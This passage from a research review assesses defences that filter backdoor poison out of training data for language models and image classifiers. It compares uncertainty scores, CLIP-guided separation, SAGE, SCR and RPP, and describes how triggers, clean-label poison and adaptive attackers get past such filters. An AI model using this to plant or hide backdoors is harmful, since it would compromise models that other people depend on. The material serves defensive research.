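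The main experiments fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, with four attacks each and a poisoning rate of 10%. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and attack success, which had ranged from 50% to 99.5%, fell to zero. The F1 score was above 97% on three datasets and about 70% to 73% on WebQA, where the filter discarded many clean examples. On unpoisoned data, it kept 97% of the examples on average and 89% on WebQA. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

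The filter's performance depends heavily on the choice of layer. With a representative layer from the middle of the network, the automatic threshold gave an F1 score of 18.2%, the same as flagging the entire dataset when 10% of it is poisoned.

All the attacks taught the model the same output, a phrase telling the user to click on a link. A longer response adds terms to the gradient, which can then spread over more directions. If the answers in the clean examples are mostly a few words long, the score may partly reflect length. Comparing poisoned examples with clean ones of equal length would show whether it does, as would testing an attack whose output is a single word.

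A further problem for any method that scores examples one at a time is that clean examples can help a model learn a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a model fine-tuned only on a small set of poisoned examples may fail to learn a backdoor, but that the same examples can plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the attacker's behaviour, and the clean examples show that it is the trigger. An attack can therefore be stronger at a lower poisoning rate, and no filter has reason to remove the clean examples that help it work.

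### Token entropy, ensembles and preference data

There is very little evidence on the uncertainty scores themselves. No published study seems to have used next-token entropy, ensemble disagreement or mutual information to filter deliberately poisoned fine-tuning or preference data.

The closest evidence on next-token uncertainty comes from models that have already been trained. *ConfGuard* (2025) detects an active backdoor by the unusually high probabilities a model gives to the tokens of the attacker's output. Detection was weaker at low poisoning rates, which the paper attributes to the model seeing too few poisoned examples to become that certain. If the same holds for training examples, well-learned poison would have unusually low next-token entropy.

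Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same request, with the better one labelled. Developers use it to teach a model which responses people want. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data. A model that predicts the better response is a two-class classifier, so a defender could apply entropy, mutual information or variance without adapting them.

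*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tested the variance of an ensemble of five preference models on comparisons that had not been deliberately poisoned. The ensemble chose the right response in 92.0% of comparisons in the lowest-variance tenth and 59.4% in the highest-variance tenth. Variance detected the ensemble's mistakes with an AUROC of 67%. High variance therefore marks comparisons that are hard to judge, but an attacker can flip the labels of easy ones.

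*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests wrong labels more directly. Its training method gives less weight to pairs where a small change to the model would greatly alter how strongly it prefers one response. When the researchers flipped preference labels, either at random or to favour shorter responses, the flipped labels were overrepresented among these unstable pairs. This somewhat supports discarding unstable examples, but the score measures sensitivity to changes in the model's weights rather than predictive uncertainty, and the researchers did not choose the flips to evade detection.

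## Which model should do the scoring, and how much data should be discarded?

An uncertainty filter needs a score, a model to make the predictions, and a cutoff in the ranking. The scoring model has usually trained on the examples it scores, so it may have learned the poison. The defender could instead train it on other parts of the suspect data, or on data the attacker could not tamper with.

### What each scoring model learns

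Suppose 2,500 of the 50,000 images in a CIFAR-10 training set carry a small patch and the label "truck", and one of them is a clear picture of a frog. A model trained on the whole set predicts "truck" for this frog with near certainty, because its training data included this image and the other 2,499 patched ones.

Confident learning scores by folds, so each example is scored by a model that wasn't trained on it. With five random folds, the model that scores the frog is still trained on about 2,000 other patched images, which again make up 5% of its data. It therefore classifies the frog as a truck, just as a backdoored model misclassifies new triggered inputs once it is in use. Holding out one image doesn't help, because a backdoor has to work on new images to be useful to the attacker.

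A model trained on trusted data has never seen the patch paired with a label. It mostly ignores those few pixels and predicts "frog".

The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and "frog" gets all the probability that "truck" doesn't. The last two columns are for a different picture, an ordinary frog that someone labelled "truck" by mistake.

| Scoring model trained on | Patched frog: probability of "truck" | Patched frog: entropy | Patched frog: loss | Mislabelled frog: probability of "truck" | Mislabelled frog: loss |
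|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same examples | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Other folds | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| Trusted data | 0.03 | 0.135 | 3.51 | 0.03 | 3.51 |

Scoring each example with a model trained on the other folds detects isolated labelling mistakes, which a model can only fit by memorising them, but it doesn't detect backdoor triggers. A model trained on trusted data detects both, but only if the score uses the label, as loss does and entropy doesn't. Even then, it misses clean-label poison, because the labels are correct and the model predicts them.

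Folds might work better if the defender knew who had supplied each example and kept each contributor's data in a single fold. An attacker with one account then could not influence the model that scores the attacker's examples. No published study seems to have tested fold scoring on a backdoor, with either kind of split. Jakubik and colleagues used folds on accidental label errors, and Dey and Islam used them only to fit a classifier on features from DINOv2, the public network that had never seen the suspect labels.

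Dey and Islam directly compared features from networks trained on the suspect data, on outside data and on clean labels. Their class-average check, like their neighbour check, worked better with the outside network's features than with the poisoned network's. For dogs relabelled as cats, the class-average check's AUPR was 4% with the poisoned network's features, barely above the 3% of a random ranking. It rose to 73% with DINOv2's features and 100% with those of a network trained on clean labels.

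Using the outside network also saves time. Running DINOv2 over the training set took 8% as long as training the final network, so checking the labels and retraining took as long as 1.08 training runs. A defence that must first train a network on the suspect data takes as long as two. But DINOv2 was already good at recognising this kind of picture, and could correctly classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images by their nearest neighbours without further training. Dey and Islam did not test it on medical scans or satellite images, where its features may be much less useful.

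### Cutting at both ends

If an outside model catches false labels and a suspicious model catches triggers, a defender can use both. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (CGD) does this with CLIP, a public model trained on image-caption pairs. CLIP can classify a picture without extra training by comparing it with the names of the classes. The method works with the loss on each example's given label and has five steps:

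1. Train a network on the suspect data and record each example's loss after five epochs.
2. Calculate each example's loss under CLIP.
3. Treat an example as poisoned if it is in the highest tenth by CLIP's loss or the lowest tenth by the network's loss.
4. Treat it as clean if it is outside both the highest fifth by CLIP's loss and the lowest fifth by the network's loss. Leave the remainder unused.
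5. Continue training the network. It learns the clean examples as usual, raises its loss on the poisoned ones, and moves its predictions for those towards CLIP's.

An image of a frog with a trigger patch and the label "truck" can fail both tests. The CLIP test is meant to catch label-only attacks such as FLIP, and the network test is meant to catch clean-label backdoors.

On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, CGD reduced the average success rate of eleven attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%, with none above 0.7%. Clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2% because some attacks had lowered it. On three other datasets, average attack success was 1% or less. Splitting the data and repairing the network took under three minutes, after about 17 minutes of initial training.

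These results come from a method that does more than filter the data. When the network continued training on the clean examples alone, without the other two parts of step 5, average attack success was still 86%. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that further clean training removes backdoors from language models slowly. The paper doesn't include a test in which a new network is trained from scratch on the examples judged clean, which would have shown what the split achieves by itself.

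The defence can work even when CLIP is inaccurate. When noise added to CLIP's outputs cut its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet to 7.5%, the defence still reduced every attack's success rate to 5% or below. It failed in one case on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits on which CLIP was right 13.4% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten classes. The BPP attack, which hides its trigger in slight changes to the colour values, kept a 100% success rate there. The success rates of two other attacks on SVHN dropped to 0.1% and 8.6%, because the defence caught their poisoned images at the suspicious network's end of the ranking.

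The paper also tested three versions of CLIP that each carried their own backdoor. The first had a different trigger from the one in the training data, the second had the same trigger but a different target class, and the third had the same trigger and target class. Neither trigger worked on the finished network more than 0.6% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point.

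This is only partly reassuring. When CLIP shares both the trigger and the target, it rates the false labels as plausible, so its end of the ranking doesn't help find the poison. Detection then depends on the suspicious network alone, and the test used BadNets, which that network detects easily. An attack whose detection depends on CLIP's end of the ranking, as BPP's seems to have on SVHN, would have been a harder test.

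### How clean is a verified set?

A trusted scoring model is only as reliable as the data used to build it. Zeng and colleagues, who developed Meta-Sift, a method for picking clean examples out of poisoned data, found that five defences failed when less than 1% of their verified sets was poisoned. *SAGE* reports that one detector, which uses 100 verified images, did worse than guessing when just one of those images was poisoned.

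Contamination at that level is likely if people check the images by eye. In the same study, 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poison that altered images without changing labels. If 1% of a dataset is poison of this kind and inspectors miss 86% of it, 100 randomly chosen images that they approve have about a 58% chance of including at least one poisoned image.

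Some defences are less fragile. The CLIP-guided paper tested four older defences using the examples it had classified as clean instead of a verified set. Most did better than they did with genuinely clean data amounting to 5% of the training set. The paper attributes this to the larger quantity of data, since about 70% passed as clean.

*SAGE* uses only 22 verified images for CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and, unusually, two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. It trains a network on a different dataset to place similar images close together. It then compares each suspect image with the 22 verified ones, giving more weight to those most similar to it, and deletes the suspect image if the poisoned ones hold at least half of the total weight.

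*SAGE* reports finding at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 in every test of three targeted clean-label attacks, while deleting between 769 and 995 images in total. Attack success was at most 5%. The method did less well against clean-label backdoors, reducing attack success from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Finding the two confirmed poisons may also take a lot of work. If 1% of the data is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of the poisons, they would have to check about 1,400 random images to find two. An organisation that has already traced an attack to some of its data would have less searching to do.

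Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, train a network on the suspect data, then use 30 verified images from each class to correct it instead of replacing it. For each suspect image, they find the mixture of same-class verified images whose internal features are closest to its own, and subtract it. For a genuine image, the remainder should be mostly noise. Poisoned images share a trigger, so their remainders should point in the same direction.

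The method first looks for a class whose shared shift is far larger than those of the other classes, then looks for poisoned images within it. Averaged over the attacks on each of three datasets, it detected more than 99.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged between 0.2% and 2.0% of the clean ones. So a model trained on suspect data can still be useful if the defender has a clean reference to compare it with. The method's weak point is the comparison between classes. Yang and colleagues assume a single target class, and a backdoor that moves every class to the next one might shift them all alike.

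### Choosing the cut without knowing the poisoning rate

A filter that discards a fixed fraction contains a guess about how much poison there is. Even with a perfect ranking, a wrong guess is costly. This is what happens to 50,000 examples if the filter always discards a tenth:

| True poisoning rate | Poisoned examples left | Clean examples lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 0 | 4,500 |
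| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 0 |

In practice, most training sets are probably not poisoned, and filtering those can only do harm. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, tested a selection of defences on both clean and poisoned data. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100, average clean accuracy was 82% under the least damaging defence but 69% under Spectral Signatures, which deletes training examples that are outliers in a network's internal features.

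A defender can avoid the guess by setting a threshold on the score. BayesClean does this in regression, and *SAGE* deletes every example that scores above one half. A defender who has known clean examples can also score those and choose the threshold that would remove, say, 5% of them. The amount deleted then depends on how much of the training set looks unlike clean data.

Models tend to be surer of examples they have trained on. If the scoring model has trained on the suspect data but not on the clean examples used for comparison, a keep-low filter would therefore discard fewer clean training examples than the intended 5%, and a keep-high filter would discard more.

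SCR's requirement that one class stand out from the rest also helps protect clean images when a dataset contains no poison. On the unpoisoned versions of all three datasets, SCR found no suspicious class and deleted nothing. When Yang and colleagues removed this requirement and searched every class of the poisoned datasets, the share of clean images flagged rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%.

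The defender must also decide whether to apply the cut across the whole dataset or within each class. Dey and Islam found that this choice can matter more than the quality of the score. SPECTRE, a refinement of Spectral Signatures, calculates its scores separately for each class, so scores from different classes aren't comparable. When they deleted the 2,728 images with the highest SPECTRE scores overall, 2,372 came from outside the class that held nearly all the poison, and the deletions removed 23% of the poison. Deleting the same number of images from that class alone would have removed 81%.

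But a defender doesn't know which class that is and has to remove images from every class. To catch 90% of the trucks relabelled as deer, SPECTRE deleted a fifth of every class, including 8,555 correctly labelled images. The class-average check on DINOv2's features caught the same share but deleted only 69 correctly labelled images.

### Rare classes and hard examples

A keep-low filter discards a disproportionate share of the clean examples from rare classes. The training data contains few examples of a rare class, so plausible models are more likely to disagree about them, and the mutual information is high. If the rare class resembles a common one, the entropy is likely to be high as well. The filter also tends to discard unusual but correctly labelled pictures of common classes, such as a truck seen from above.

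A filter might discard the most uncertain 20% of a dataset containing 9,800 photographs of common birds and 200 of a rare species. If that 20% includes 60% of the rare photographs, the filter removes 120 of them and leaves 80, but it removes only about 19% of the common ones. Overall test accuracy would hardly reveal this, since the rare species makes up 2% of the data. If the defender then retrains the scoring model on the remaining data and filters again, the model will have even fewer examples of the rare species to learn from and will probably be even less certain about it.

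Discarding the same share of examples within each class would limit the damage, but it would still remove the least typical members of each class. No published study seems to have measured how many rare-class examples a keep-low filter deletes, so it is unclear how serious the problem is in practice.

Class imbalance also helps the attacker. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) shrank nine of the ten classes in MNIST, then added a trigger to some of the remaining images in those classes and relabelled them as the large class. With extreme imbalance, 18 poisoned images, or 0.3% of the dataset, were enough for an attack success rate above 95%. The model is already biased towards the large class, so the trigger doesn't have to shift its predictions as far.

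Their detector, randomized probability perturbation (RPP), avoids statistics about whole classes and looks at how stable each prediction is. It adds random noise ε to an image a few times and averages the largest change in any class's probability:

**(1/J) Σ_j max_c |q(c | x) − q(c | x + ε_j)|**

Three noisy copies of each image (J = 3) were enough for RPP. A trigger tends to keep controlling the prediction when noise is added, so poisoned images have low scores. Like the keep-high filters, RPP deletes low-scoring examples, in this case those below the 5th percentile of 100 clean images' scores. If class imbalance makes every prediction more stable, the clean images' scores fall too, which lowers the threshold. In one dataset, the threshold was around 0.5 when the classes were balanced and about 0.001 when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

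The table shows results averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

| Detector | Ratio 2: poison caught | Ratio 2: clean flagged | Ratio 100: poison caught | Ratio 100: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPP | 91% | 11% | 71% | 13% |
| STRIP | 51% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Activation clustering | 37% | 18% | 15% | 2% |

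Imbalance also weakened RPP, though less than it weakened the other two. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally unbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, RPP caught 75% to 87% of the poisoned images and flagged 11% to 24% of the clean ones.

Those false alarms are well above the limit of about 6% that Lin and colleagues derive for a 5% cut and 100 clean images. They assume in their proof that clean training images and the clean comparison images have the same distribution of scores. If the network is more stable on images it has trained on, that assumption fails in a way that produces extra false alarms. Lin and colleagues also warn that unrepresentative comparison images could make false alarms uneven across classes, especially for under-represented groups.

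### How to test a filter

Measuring how well a check ranks images is a poor substitute for retraining, and this is true of other checks besides confident learning. Dey and Islam used five checks separately to delete 2,728 images from the dataset with dogs relabelled as cats, and trained a new network on the images left after each deletion. All five checks used DINOv2's features.

| Check | AUROC | AUPR | Attack success after retraining |
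|---|---|---|---|
| Share of neighbours with another label | 96.7% | 35% | 53.6% |
| Similarity to neighbours | 97.1% | 42% | 56.9% |
| Distance from class average | 95.1% | 67% | 23.0% |
| The same, with outliers left out of the average | 95.1% | 73% | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 95.9% | 35% | 67.3% |

The two checks with the lowest AUROC gave the safest networks. AUPR depends more on the top of the ranking, where the deletions happen, and was the better guide here. However, the first and last rows have nearly the same AUPR but differ by 14 points in attack success.

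The attack success rate due to ordinary errors also varies between attacks. A network trained on entirely correct labels still classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore mean that the defence had completely stopped the first attack, but that a backdoor remained in the second.

Random deletion is the other necessary comparison. Yang and colleagues deleted as many images from each class as SCR had, but chose them at random. They also removed exactly the poisoned images, which no real defender could do. These are the average attack success rates after retraining:

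| Dataset | Random deletion | SCR | Exact removal of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Without a defence, every attack in the comparison succeeded at least 80% of the time, so random deletion alone gave some protection on the two larger datasets. SCR deletes mostly from the attacked class, so randomly deleting the same number of examples from each class as SCR does also removes a good deal of the poison.

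One result in *SAGE* can't be interpreted because it lacks such a control. EPIC, the method by Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman that drops examples with isolated gradients, removed about 20,000 of 50,000 images but only 60 of the 500 poisoned ones. This raised the poisoning rate from 1% to about 1.5%, yet attack success fell from 95% to 5%. EPIC may have removed the few poisoned images that mattered, as its inventors argue, or the attack may fail on any training set that is 40% smaller.

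Results on one kind of attack are a poor predictor of results on others. PSBD, the dropout method that looked strong in its own paper, caught 74% of the poison on average when Yang and colleagues tested it against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. It caught nearly all the poison from most of the attacks, but only 14%, 2.6% and 0.2% from three clean-label attacks. Yang and colleagues chose the attacks and settings, and their own method did best, but tuning is unlikely to explain gaps that large.

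The poisoning rate matters as much. In Abad and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, average attack success under Spectral Signatures was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 64% at 1% and 95% at 20%. Under Meta-Sift it was 8%, 23% and 68% at the same rates, but clean accuracy was only about 12%. On the much larger ImageNet, Meta-Sift kept attack success below 1% and clean accuracy at about 71%, better than any other defence they tried. They used each defence's default settings, as many users would, which may explain some of the variation. When they repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half the defences, so a single run isn't enough to judge a defence.

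Only 58% of the papers in the review considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Lin and colleagues considered one who uses a weaker trigger and compensates with a 10% poisoning rate. RPP caught 99.7% of the poisoned samples on balanced data but only 71% at an imbalance ratio of 100.

When Dey and Islam gave their attacker the defender's scoring code, the ranking of the defences reversed. The attacker could flip 579 dog labels while staying under the class-average check's cutoff, but only 5 while staying under the cutoff of the cruder check, which counts neighbours with a different label. The class-average check caught 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, while the neighbour count caught 58.5% of the same flips. A count of 20 neighbours can take only 21 values, so the attacker has few small steps for lowering a score.

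However, switching to a check that the attacker hadn't targeted did not clearly reduce the attack's success. With 5% of the data deleted, the neighbour count caught 45% of the flips chosen to evade the class-average check, while the class-average check caught 28%. After retraining, the attack succeeded 22% and 24% of the time respectively, which is too close to tell apart. Either check lowered the success rate by only four or five points compared with no deletion, so the attack must have succeeded less than 30% of the time even when nothing was deleted. An attacker who ignores the check succeeds 95% of the time, so most of the protection came from forcing the attacker to choose inconspicuous flips. A stronger attacker might lose less, because this one chose which labels to flip but did not redesign the attack around the check.
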